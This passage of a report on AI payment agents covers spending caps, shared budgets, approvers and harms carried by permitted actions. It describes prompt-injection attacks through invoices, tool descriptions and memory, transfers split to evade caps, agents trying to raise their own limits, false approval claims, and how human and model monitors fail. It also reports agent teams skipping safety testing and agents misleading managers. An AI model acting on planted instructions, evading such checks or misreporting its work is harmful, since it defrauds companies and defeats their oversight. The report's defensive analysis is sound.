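The ceiling also depends on when the daily cap resets. If it resets at midnight, the agent can spend $20,000 just before and another $20,000 just after. Seven days that start at noon include parts of eight calendar days, which raises the ceiling to $160,000. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, avoids this by applying its daily limit to the previous 24 hours, and it also has rolling weekly and monthly limits. A weekly limit of $60,000 would cut the accounts-payable agent's ceiling from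 $140,000 to $60,000 and still allow three $20,000 days a week.

### Why a cap on each payment isn't enough

A cap on each payment doesn't limit the number of payments. Under a $5,000 cap, stealing $200,000 takes 40 payments, and under a $500 cap it takes 400. The extra payments would take a human thief a lot of time, but an agent can make them quickly. Each payment is within the rules, so a gate that doesn't track earlier payments won't block any of them.

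*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a limit of 500 on the total an agent could transfer in a day. The attacks either split a large transfer into small ones or tried to change the limit. A gate that judged each request separately was 50% accurate with four of the five models that produced results, and 98.3% accurate with the fifth. A gate that kept a running total was right every time and blocked no legitimate transfers. The test was small, and the researchers present it as an illustration, but the result is to be expected because transfers that are each under the limit can add up to more than it.

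A cap on a total amount can also let through many small payments, so it may help to limit the number of payments too. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that approves four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units and a substitute recipient for each, but allows only one substitution. The company then decides to switch the recipient of the 12-unit payment, and the payments fall due before the payment system can verify which version is current. A manipulated agent can pay the 12 units to the old recipient and send some of the other payments to substitutes.

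A limit on the amount substituted must be at least 12 units, or it would block the switch the company wants. All three 4-unit substitutions fit under that limit, so 24 units go to the wrong recipients. A limit of one substitution lets only one of them through, and the loss is 16 units. Zheng and colleagues prove that no rule could guarantee a smaller loss without blocking something the company had approved.

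The benefit of limiting how many payments can change depends on the payments in the batch. In simulated batches of 16 to 64 bank payments, the limit cut the worst-case loss by 16% to 17% when a quarter of the payments could change. In the larger batches, it cut the loss by less than 3% when only one payment could change. It makes no difference if all the payments are the same size.

Groups of agents can also exceed a company's limit without any attacker. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents, each with a limit of $50,000 per order, at a company that could tolerate losing $250,000 in a day. When a supplier's prices started to rise, all the agents had reason to buy at once. Every order was within its agent's limit, but the total exposure exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times that limit. The total stayed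 within the company's limit with ten agents but reached 48 times the limit with a thousand. A shared budget kept it within the limit for every group size.

The researchers also simulated an attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces small enough to pass each agent's limit. With separate limits, the full amount went through. With the shared budget, $459,000 went through, however finely the attacker split the transfer. That total is more than $250,000 because the budget counts only the part of each payment that the company is unlikely to recover.

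Agents that read the same text are also likely to fail together. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined published runs of the simulated workplace AgentDojo in which agents doing different tasks came across the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of those runs took the same outside action. If five sub-agents read the same inbox and have separate counters, all five might fall for the same email, so the company should plan for losing the full $700,000.

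### Sharing one limit between agents

A company can divide its daily limit among its agents or have them all draw on the same total. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) takes the first approach, with a software library that deducts any allowance an agent gives a sub-agent from the agent's own. If the main agent has $20,000 and gives five sub-agents $4,000 each, it has nothing left, and the combined limit is still $20,000.

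Version 0.0.3 of the library accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $20,000 could raise its own budget to $25,000 by giving a sub-agent an allowance of −$5,000. It also let agents keep running after their dollar budget had run out. Sikaroudi fixed both problems in version 0.0.4. The library still relies on the application to report each dollar amount, so unreported payments don't count towards the budget.

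Dividing the limit can block legitimate payments. A sub-agent with $4,000 can't pay a $4,500 invoice, even if the other four have spent nothing. A shared total avoids this but lets one agent use up the whole amount. A compromise is to share the total but cap how much of it each agent can use. In one of Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulations, limiting a misbehaving group of agents to 60% of the budget raised the share of work that another group could complete from 48% to 89%.

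A shared total can also fail when several agents pay at the same time. Suppose five sub-agents have together spent $15,000 of their $20,000 daily cap, and each wants to make a $5,000 payment. If they all check the total at the same moment, each finds enough left and pays. The day's total then reaches $40,000, twice the cap.

To prevent this, the gate has to set the money aside before making the payment. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, distinguishes a preliminary check, which sets nothing aside, from a reservation, which is made before an action runs and sets aside the most it could use. With reservations, the first sub-agent to request money would get the last $5,000 and the gate would refuse the other four. When the action ends, the system replaces the reservation with the amount actually used. ToolFence keeps a use reserved while the outcome is unknown, but Agent libOS charges the maximum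 if it has no better measurement. Each charge also counts against the agent's parent and every agent above that, so an agent can't get a bigger allowance by creating sub-agents.

Agent libOS applies this to resources such as tool calls, data and computing time, but not to money. *AESP* does something similar for payments. It checks the budget and reserves the amount without handling any other request in between.

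A gate must also add the new payment to the total before deciding whether to allow it. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes budgets that the system checks only between actions, so one action can exceed the budget before the next is stopped. This may be unavoidable with computing costs, which are often unknown until the action finishes. But a gate can read the amount of a payment before allowing it. If the gate checked only whether the day's total was still below $20,000, the agent could spend almost $25,000.

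### When the ceiling holds

The formula holds only if the gate counts every way the agent can spend money. If the agent also had a company card with its own $20,000 daily limit, the weekly ceiling would double to $280,000. EPCOR (2022), a US payments association, advises banks to consider a customer's total exposure across bank transfers, wires and other products when setting a limit. The same problem arises with the cost of running agents. OpenAI lets developers cap the length of a model's response, and *Token Budgets* (2026) notes that this cap can't be bypassed but doesn't limit total spending across several AI providers.

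The agent must also be unable to raise its own limit or restart the count. In the test by Wu and colleagues, the agent tried to change the daily limit but failed because it lacked the privileges. The attacker who robbed Bankrbot's wallet got around such a restriction by first sending Grok's wallet a membership token that raised Grok's permissions. Zheng and colleagues warn that renewing an agent's credentials must not reset its allowance. Otherwise, an agent that could get new credentials after every few payments would never reach its daily cap.

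Someone also has to set the limit. AP2, a protocol for payments by agents, supports cumulative budgets, and according to its *Security and Privacy Considerations*, enforcing the user's limits keeps the worst-case losses "strictly bounded" even if an attacker manipulates the agent. But *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) found that one of two sample shopping agents in a recent version of AP2 sets no limits. That agent is for purchases that a user confirms, so the user might catch a bad one, but a developer who reused its code for an unattended agent would have no ceiling on losses.

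Finally, the losses must be measurable and add up. Money usually meets this condition, since ten losses of $2,000 come to $20,000. Information doesn't, because an assistant with permission to read someone's calendar, location, email and contacts might combine them to learn about a relationship that none of them reveals alone. Surapani and colleagues reviewed ten kinds of control and found that eight didn't limit what an agent can learn by combining permitted sources, and the other two limited it only partially. They call this one of the two main unresolved gaps in authorisation for agents.

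This means the formula can't put a ceiling on a leak of customer records, or on other harms that have no amount attached. Companies can still limit total payments, because a gate can add up the amounts.

Even with money, counting only what the company expects to lose after refunds and recoveries is risky. In one of Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulations, an event that affected many purchases cut the average share recovered from 75% to 25%. Real losses then exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, although they appeared to be within budget. Counting the full amount of every payment, as the formula here does, avoids this error but blocks more work. When the estimates were right, a budget based on expected losses allowed 1.8 times as much spending as one based on full amounts.

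An attacker can also do damage without stealing more than the ceiling. If the agent spends the whole $20,000 on fake invoices early in the day, the gate will block payments to real suppliers until the next day.

### Choosing the limit

EPCOR advises banks to match a customer's limit to what the customer normally sends. For example, a business that never sends more than $5,000 a month shouldn't have a monthly limit of $50,000. The accounts-payable agent's limit would likewise be based on how much the company paid on past days.

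*Trident* (2026) shows one way to turn such a record into a limit, though it caps how much untrusted text can influence an agent's decisions instead of how much money the agent can spend. The researchers measured this influence in successful runs without attacks and set the cap at the 95th percentile. For payments, a company could choose a daily cap that it would have exceeded on 5% of past working days, so it would need extra approval about once a month.

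A tighter cap can quickly increase the amount of work lost. *Trident* estimates that with a cap below the 95th percentile, the agent's task completion rate under attack would fall by 8 to 15 percentage points for most of the models tested.

A company could instead start with the most it can afford to lose. If that is $70,000 and it checks payments weekly, the daily cap should be $10,000. If that cap would block too many real invoices, the company can keep the $20,000 cap and check twice as often. A $20,000 daily cap with a weekly check allows the same maximum loss as a $140,000 daily cap with a daily check, so the company can choose based on whether blocked payments or extra checks are more expensive.

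Mohammadi and Bindschaedler varied the size of the budget to measure this trade-off. A budget equal to the loss the company could tolerate let through all routine purchases before the price rise, but only 14% of purchases after it. Half that budget still let through 93% of the routine purchases, while double that budget allowed losses above the tolerable level in up to a third of runs. The greatest disruption came when the budget ran out, because routine purchases then stopped too. Letting someone approve up to 50 more purchases in each period restored most of the routine purchases, but added $75,000 in exposure.

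### Limits set for people

A limit that works for a clerk may not be enough for an agent, because it may depend on how fast people work. Suppose a clerk can pay up to $5,000 at a time and has no other limit. If each payment takes ten minutes to enter, the clerk can make about 48 in an eight-hour day, or $240,000 in total. An agent that made one payment a second could empty a $2,000,000 account with 400 payments in less than seven minutes. The company therefore has to limit the number of payments the agent can make, which it never had to do for the clerk.

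An agent can also use up the $20,000 daily cap in a few seconds by making four payments of $5,000. If a colleague noticed something wrong after an hour, a clerk might still have most of the day's allowance left, but the agent would have none. An hourly limit would give staff time to step in.

Stopping the agents after a loss appears is less reliable. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested a system that halted all the agents once observed losses reached the company's limit. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when the system received loss information instantly, and reached 2.2 times when the information arrived a twentieth of a day late.

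A clerk's limit can also be too low for an agent. If one agent does the work of four clerks who could each pay $20,000 a day, a $20,000 cap would block many real invoices. But raising the cap to $80,000 would increase the weekly ceiling to $560,000, and an attacker could reach it by fooling one agent instead of four people. The company could allow $80,000 a day for existing suppliers whose invoices match an order and a delivery record, and keep the $2,000 cap on new payees.

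## Who gives the second approval, and how often does it catch a bad action?

A second approval can come from a person, another model or a fixed rule. People are poor at catching bad actions when requests keep arriving. In a 2026 experiment by Anthropic, people approved a dangerous command about six times in seven, while an automated classifier blocked nearly nine in ten of the same commands. But a model can do much worse than that classifier if it makes the same mistakes as the agent it is checking.

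The loss ceiling doesn't cover payments above the accounts-payable agent's $5,000 cap, so the company's protection against bad payments of that size depends on how reliably the approver rejects them.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

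Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The classifier from Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers rejected only six commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943.

The testers also showed approval fatigue, a decline in attention over the course of a session. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

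Anthropic sells the product that contains the classifier, and it published these results while announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers also weren't guarding their own systems, so they had little to lose by clicking "approve". An accountant who has to answer for a missing $14,200 might catch many more bad actions. Anthropic reports that real users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that figure doesn't show whether they are more careful than the testers. Most prompts are probably for safe commands, so attentive users would approve nearly all of them too.

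The 89% applies to commands that were clearly dangerous. In an earlier test by Anthropic, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, which makes sense only if the reviewers take more care than the testers did.

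People did better in a shorter study. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Those who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of the seven. The requests were few and in plain language, and more than a third were bad, which probably kept them alert. They were also much stricter about some actions than others, with 88% letting the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% letting it post publicly that they were travelling.

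Another group in Yan's study first wrote standing rules for categories such as spending money. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that the assistant asked about. It is unclear why they were more lenient. A company that writes "ask a manager" into its policy has also put off the decision, so the protection depends on what the manager decides.

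### What a reviewer should see

Users of Claude Code reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of plans, according to Anthropic. This suggests that people look more closely at a whole plan. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the higher rate isn't evidence that they are better at spotting danger. A plan also can't cover instructions that the agent hasn't read yet. If a manager approves "pay this morning's invoices", someone or something still has to check the account numbers.

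Most approval prompts in commercial products show a single line with the raw command, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Users sometimes can't judge the action from that line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found 31 in which the prompt didn't tell the user enough. For example, a user who approves running a setup script also approves whatever code is inside it. In accounts payable, "Pay $14,200 to this supplier?" looks routine even if the supplier's account number changed yesterday.

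*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much difference it makes what information the reviewer sees. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only, but the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send that. A reviewer who sees only the last step has no reason to object, because the recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless.

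Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four screens.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
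| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Spelling out the consequence seemed to help further, but with only 20 people per screen, that difference could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. They might approve a larger share at work, where harmful requests are rare and people stop expecting them.

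The extra time is manageable for payments. At 33.2 seconds each, reviewing 200 invoices a month would take less than two hours, about an hour more than with the short description. A programmer who gets hundreds of prompts a day can't spend that long on each one.

For an invoice, the screen should show the order, the delivery record, whether the account number matches the supplier register, and when it last changed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests also showing whether an action can be undone. A manager might reasonably take longer over an instant transfer than over a payment that the company can cancel until tomorrow.

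### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose the agent that prepares payments (the maker) accepts 5% of fraudulent invoices. A second check matters only for that 5%. If the checker's mistakes are independent of the maker's, the share of fraudulent invoices that get paid is the maker's failure rate multiplied by the checker's. If the checker is a person who misses 86.4%, as the testers did, that share is 0.05 × 0.864, or 4.3%.

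| Second check | Share of bad payments it misses | Fraudulent invoices paid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5% |
| Person early in a session | 83% | 4.2% |
| Person on average | 86.4% | 4.3% |
| Person after 50 or more prompts | 95% | 4.8% |
| Classifier | 11% | 0.55% |
| Any checker with the same weakness as the maker | Up to 100% | Up to 5% |

These figures assume that people and classifiers would do as well with invoices as they did with commands, which nobody has shown. But the last row applies to any kind of check, including human approval, as Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders showed.

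### Models tend to make the same mistakes

The classifier brings the figure down to 0.55% only if it misses 11% of the payments that fooled the maker. Those payments come from invoices convincing enough to fool one language model, so a second will probably miss more of them than it would in a random sample of fraud.

Even people and models tend to miss some of the same bad actions. In the Anthropic experiment, testers caught 14.6% of the commands the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it missed.

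Models tend to make the same errors as each other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each model was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the models always err together. The models made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

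If the maker fails with probability *p*, the checker fails with probability *q*, and their errors have correlation *r*, both fail with probability:

*pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

With *p* = 5%, *q* = 11% and *r* = 0.56, this comes to 4.4%, which is eight times the figure for an independent classifier and slightly worse than the figure for an independent person. This is only a rough guide, because choosing the better answer is a different task from spotting fraud, but it does show that a checker with a good test score can add very little.

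Choosing the second model from another company may not help much. In the same study, leading models' errors were about as correlated across companies as within one. Their errors were much less correlated with those of small open models (0.07), but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Adding more models to the panel doesn't solve this problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine older models from seven developers provided about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

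People's mistakes probably vary more than models' do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A person who checks carefully may therefore catch a fraud that every model misses.

The second approval is least independent when the agent approves its own payment in the same conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found that they often judged an action more leniently when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own work. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a planted instruction. Merely telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. An approving agent should therefore start a new conversation for each payment,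 although this removes the leniency but not the errors that two copies of a model share.

### When each agent leaves the check to another

Adding a second agent can also make the first one less careful. The preparing agent may rely on the approver to compare the invoice with the order, while the approver treats the comparison as the preparer's job.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found this kind of diffusion of responsibility in teams of Claude models. In one task, a single agent or a team of nine wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to put either safety or cost first.

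Teams generally wrote programs that caught fewer cases than a single agent's programs did. The share caught was 59 percentage points lower with Mythos Preview and 36 points lower with Opus 4.7, but only about one point lower with Sonnet 4.6. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix it when they saw that it was missing sick patients. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. They explained the gap less well in a second task, recommending news articles, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points.

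Having a reviewer approve each agent's work didn't reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any agent's work, helped more. Combining this with a written statement of the safety requirements was the most reliable remedy.

The study had no attackers and used only Claude models, so it is indirect evidence about approving payments. But it suggests that a company should make one approver responsible for the whole payment, including the checks that other agents were supposed to make.

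### Claims that someone has already approved

An attacker may also try to skip the second approval by claiming it has already happened. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 35 tasks, some of which include such claims. In one task, a colleague's note falsely states that an engineer has signed off on exceeding a computing quota. In another, a caller who wants to change the email address on an account claims to have a manager's authorisation. In a third, the user cites approval from the compliance department for sending out a template that came from a malicious email.

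Across all tasks, attacks succeeded in 26.9% of runs when the agent worked alone and 41.1% when a simulated user took part. The rate rose from 4.0% to 16.9% in the group of tasks about impersonating customers and managers, and from 48.9% to 54.1% in the group about computing resources. Both groups include tasks without false approvals, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of false approvals. None of the 14 models is among the strongest of late 2026, and the Claude models did much better than most of the others.

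Aleksandrov and colleagues propose that refunds and account changes should require a verification step that doesn't depend on the conversation, though they haven't tested this. AGATE's gate already works this way, because it never accepts an approval from the text of an email. But a manager who reads a false claim such as "the finance director has already agreed to this" may still look less closely before giving the real approval. The approval screen should take earlier approvals from the company's own records and show when there are none.

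### What makes a second approval independent

The information approvers read can matter more than the number of approvers. Zanolini (2026) tested this in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* with simulated payments to suppliers. Each approving model compared a proposed payment with one of three records: the emailed invoice, the company's own record of the supplier, or the supplier's online portal.

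Whenever an attack reliably got models to approve a fraud, the false information was in the record they were reading, and models that read the other records weren't fooled. This was true of twelve small models and of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. A forged invoice may contain nothing that looks wrong, so a better model doesn't help if the invoice is the only evidence, and having three strong models read it amounts to a single check.

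Zanolini proposes counting sources instead of votes. A payment goes ahead only if the models that approve it have read at least two different records between them. With the small models, this rule and the best vote-counting rule each let through about 0.1% of frauds. But in a test that included attempts to get correct payments blocked, the two-source rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the vote-counting rule blocked 7.4%.

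The two-source rule had one serious failure, when an attack caused so many of the small models to reject correct payments that the only ones still approving had all read the invoice. Adding a simple program that compares each payment with the supplier record fixed this, because persuasive text can't change the program's result. The tests assumed that whoever requested the payment was honest.

It can also help to keep some evidence from the approver. Anthropic's classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the documents it has read, so neither can influence the classifier directly. When Anthropic added that material, the classifier got worse at catching agents that had overstepped. But without it, the classifier can't trace where a value came from. A payment approver could likewise see the invoice amount but not the email's explanation of why the payment is urgent.

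A human approver should be someone other than the person who asked for the payment. The approver can also get evidence that the agent's tools don't provide, for example by asking the warehouse whether the goods arrived.

The safest way to check a new or changed bank account is to confirm it through a separate channel. Replying to an email about a supplier's change of bank proves nothing, because a fraudster may control the mailbox. Someone should call the supplier on a number that the company already had, not the one on the invoice. The call can expose the fraud even if the email has convinced everyone who read it. Calling takes too long to do for every payment, but new and changed accounts should be rare enough to check this way. As with the list of verified accounts, the agent must not be able to edit the stored phone number.

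## Which harms pass through actions the agent is allowed to take?

An agent can do harm in at least six ways without breaking its rules. It can put a wrong value into a permitted action, combine harmless steps into a harmful whole, reveal information, or mislead someone in words. It can also misuse a general tool such as a browser, or serve a dishonest user who writes the rules. Better controls exist for most of these, but they block some legitimate work or take effort to maintain. Harm done in words is the hardest to control this way because it involves no tool call to block.

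### The right action with the wrong value

Suppose the accounts-payable agent pays a genuine invoice, for the right amount, into a fraudster's account. The company wanted this invoice paid, the agent used the right tool, and only the account number is wrong.

Fixing the agent's plan in advance, as CaMeL does, gives the agent what *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls control-flow integrity. An invoice can affect which planned branch the agent takes but can't add a step. This doesn't by itself prevent harm through permitted actions. If the plan is "read the invoice, find the account number, pay that account", whoever wrote the invoice still chooses the account.

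*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) states this point precisely for information leaks. It compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same gate, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker can't use it to distinguish any two values of the user's data that the reference agent would keep indistinguishable.

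In one example, the plan reads Alice's private notes and an incoming email, asks a second model to write a reply based on both, and sends the reply. The second model has no tools, but the email can still make it quote the notes in the reply, which the plan then sends to the attacker. The reference agent makes the same calls in the same order, and only the text in the last call differs. Dongol's proofs don't cover misdirected payments, but a false account number would reach the payment tool in the same way.

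Models also seem to resist this kind of attack less well. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares planted instructions that are unrelated to the user's task, such as changing a password, with ones that stay close to it. For example, if a user wants to set up a recurring payment of 50, the planted instruction might ask for 51, or for a start date one day later. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded in AgentDojo's simulated workplace.

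| Model | Unrelated action | Related but incorrect | Related and harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |

The last column is the better guide to fraud, since a payment that starts a day late does little damage. The scoring may also explain part of the gap. Related attacks needed only to produce the right tool call, while unrelated ones had to change the simulated accounts or files. The model that wrote the related attacks had also seen the correct answer, which a fraudster might not know. Still, all seven models tested did worse on both kinds of related attack.

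A better control accepts account numbers only from the supplier register. CaMeL can enforce this because it tracks each value's source and, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, who may read it. However, a new supplier's first payment has to wait until someone has verified the account.

Amounts are harder to check because the invoice is often the only source. In an example from *VIGIL* (2026), a user asks an agent to pay the exact amount in a file, but the tool that reads the file returns a fake system notice and the agent pays 9,999 instead. A purchase order would expose the change, but an electricity bill has no purchase order. The company could compare the bill with earlier ones, but it might not notice if a fraudster added 10%. Values can also be wrong without an attacker. Mao, Wang and colleagues point out in *SoK* (2026) that an agent can reason correctly about a trade and then make a unit-conversion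 mistake in the transaction.

### Harm made of harmless steps

*AGATE* gives the example of a maintenance guide that tells an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into a DNS record. DNS is the internet's directory of domain names, and outsiders can look up its records. The value is actually the server's API credential, a kind of password that programs use. Reading a file and updating a DNS record are both routine, but together they publish the credential.

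The researchers tested a version of this with a dummy value and no gate. On both platforms they tried, the agent put the value into the DNS request. In four other tests, the data looked like a credential, and the agents either stopped or removed the sensitive part. This suggests that a harmless-looking name helps the attack, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

Permission to read a value is separate from permission to send it, so a gate can catch an agent leaking a value from a file through a DNS update by tracking the value between the two steps. *AGATE*'s rules would block the update if the gate had registered the file as a source and the domain was not on the trusted list. *AGATE* derives this result from its rules and doesn't test it. An agent might also encode the value before sending it. The design includes decoding for three common formats, but the tests didn't use it.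 Tracking also blocks some legitimate copying.

A company can't avoid this problem by approving tools one at a time. In Dongol's simplest example, an agent that can only read email is secure, and so is one that can only fetch web pages, but an agent that can do both will leak information. Limiting the number of messages doesn't necessarily help either. In another example, the gate allows one message, and the agent follows a planted instruction to use it to send a secret code. The gate then blocks the legitimate reply.

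Dongol describes a simpler control, called a fence, which takes away certain tools as soon as the agent reads anything untrusted. Dongol proves that, under the stated assumptions, a fence prevents every additional leak, whatever the plan, if it covers every tool a planted instruction could call and the agent never gets those tools back. An agent that handles one email after another can have the tools back only in a fresh session that has kept nothing from the earlier emails.

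Restricting an agent's actions after it reads untrusted text blocks more useful work when its task requires those actions. In a reported attack on coding agents, a stranger posted an issue on a public project with instructions to publish information from the user's private projects. Blocking the agent from publishing would have stopped the attack, but it would also have stopped the agent from submitting a fix. An accounts-payable agent has to pay after reading an invoice, so it can't lose its payment tool. It could lose the ability to send email and open web pages, while other rules check its payments.

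### Information that gets out

Companies limit what an agent can spend much more often than what it can read. An agent that answers suppliers' questions may have access to every invoice, contract and email in the department, because nobody knows in advance which one it will need.

An agent can leak what it has read even without an email tool. Dongol describes an attack on ChatGPT, reported in 2024, in which a web page or document got the assistant to store an instruction in its long-term memory. In later conversations, the assistant displayed an image whose web address contained the user's messages. Loading the image sent those messages to the attacker.

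Even a request to read something can leak information. Suppose a planted instruction tells the agent to open one of the attacker's web pages if a secret is 0 and a different page if it isn't. The attacker runs the server, so they can see which page the agent opened and learn whether the secret is 0. This is a problem for controls that treat reading as safe. *Revisable by Design* (2026), for example, sorts actions by whether an agent can undo them, and says that actions that leave the outside world unchanged never need undoing. That would seem to include opening a page, even though doing so can reveal information about the secret to the attacker.

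A company that overpays a supplier by $1,000 can deduct the money from the next invoice, but it can't take back a customer list it sent to a stranger, because the stranger keeps a copy. It can replace a leaked password, but not a customer's medical history. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving enough information before each destructive action to reverse it, but warns that this may not work for sent emails and published messages. It recommends human approval for irreversible actions that affect outside systems.

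Controls on disclosure therefore have to work before the information leaves. Holding outgoing messages for an hour gives someone time to cancel a bad one, but it slows every reply and helps only if someone checks the messages. Giving the agent access to one supplier's records at a time limits what a single email can extract, but the agent then needs further permission to answer a question that involves two suppliers.

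Rules about who may read each value give stronger protection but can block the whole task. When Dongol adds such a rule to the example with Alice's notes, it stops the leak whatever the second model writes. It also blocks the honest reply, because the gate treats anything the model writes after seeing the notes as private. The rule still misses some leaks. If the plan sends "1" or "0" depending on the second model's answer, both messages count as public, but an attacker can learn one fact about the notes from which one is sent. CaMeL has a stricter mode that aims to prevent this.

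### Harm in words alone

In a test case from *SecPO* (2026), a user asks an agent to diagnose a patient. The correct diagnosis is internal haemorrhoids, but someone has added an instruction to the description of one of the agent's tools. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, follows the instruction and diagnoses a different condition. The patient could get the wrong treatment even though the agent has changed no records and sent no messages.

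Gong and colleagues found that current models are vulnerable to this too. When the task was to answer from a document, unrelated planted instructions worked on GPT-5.6 Sol in 0.4% of cases, while instructions to give a plausible wrong answer worked in 33.0%. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 2.4% and 19.2%. Harmful answers were less common, at 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.1% for Claude Opus 5. One planted instruction was to tell a laboratory worker to connect an ammeter across the terminals of an electrolysis cell, which could cause a short circuit.

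Security engineers have no standard way to describe this problem. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches ten risks of language models to the closest entries in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses. It finds no direct match for misleading content, because this comes from what the model writes and not from a flaw in the code.

A company could treat each reply as a tool call and have a gate check it, but a fixed rule can't tell whether medical advice is right. A second model or a person could judge the reply's meaning, but this would have all the problems of a second approval. For narrow jobs, the company could limit the agent to a few set replies. The accounts-payable agent might be allowed to tell suppliers only that an invoice is paid, on hold or rejected, with the details taken from the company's records. The agent then couldn't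 explain an unusual case, and a medical adviser with the same restriction would be useless.

An agent's words can also cause harm by misleading the people who control it. If the agent wrongly tells a manager that it has confirmed a supplier's new account, the manager may approve the payment, and the gate will accept the approval because it is genuine. Showing the manager the company's own records makes this less likely. But if a user asks how to make a weapon, requiring approval for later actions can't prevent the harm, because the answer itself is dangerous.

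### Tools that can do almost anything

A rule for a payment tool can refer to the payee and the amount, but a mouse click provides much less information for a rule to use. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that the same instruction to click at a position on the screen could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is there. A company that lets an agent click therefore allows all of these actions.

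Foerster and colleagues tried fixing the agent's plan before the agent sees the screen. The plan has to include a response to everything that might appear, so plans needed about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for tasks in AgentDojo. On a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, agents with this protection kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without it.

An attacker can also steer the agent into a branch that the plan allows. Plans usually include a step for closing cookie notices, so an attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like one. The agent clicks it and lands on the attacker's site without leaving its plan. Checking the screenshot against the page's code isn't a reliable defence, because the attacker can make the code look like a cookie notice too.

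Command lines create a similar problem. *AGATE* can hold an agent's changes to its memory files until the operator approves them, but only if the agent uses the ordinary file-writing tools. A shell command that makes the same change needs a separate check. In one deployment, after the operators restricted the agent's ability to run commands, successful attacks through its reading tools rose from three to eight. The researchers didn't compare the same attacks before and after, so the restriction may not have caused the rise.

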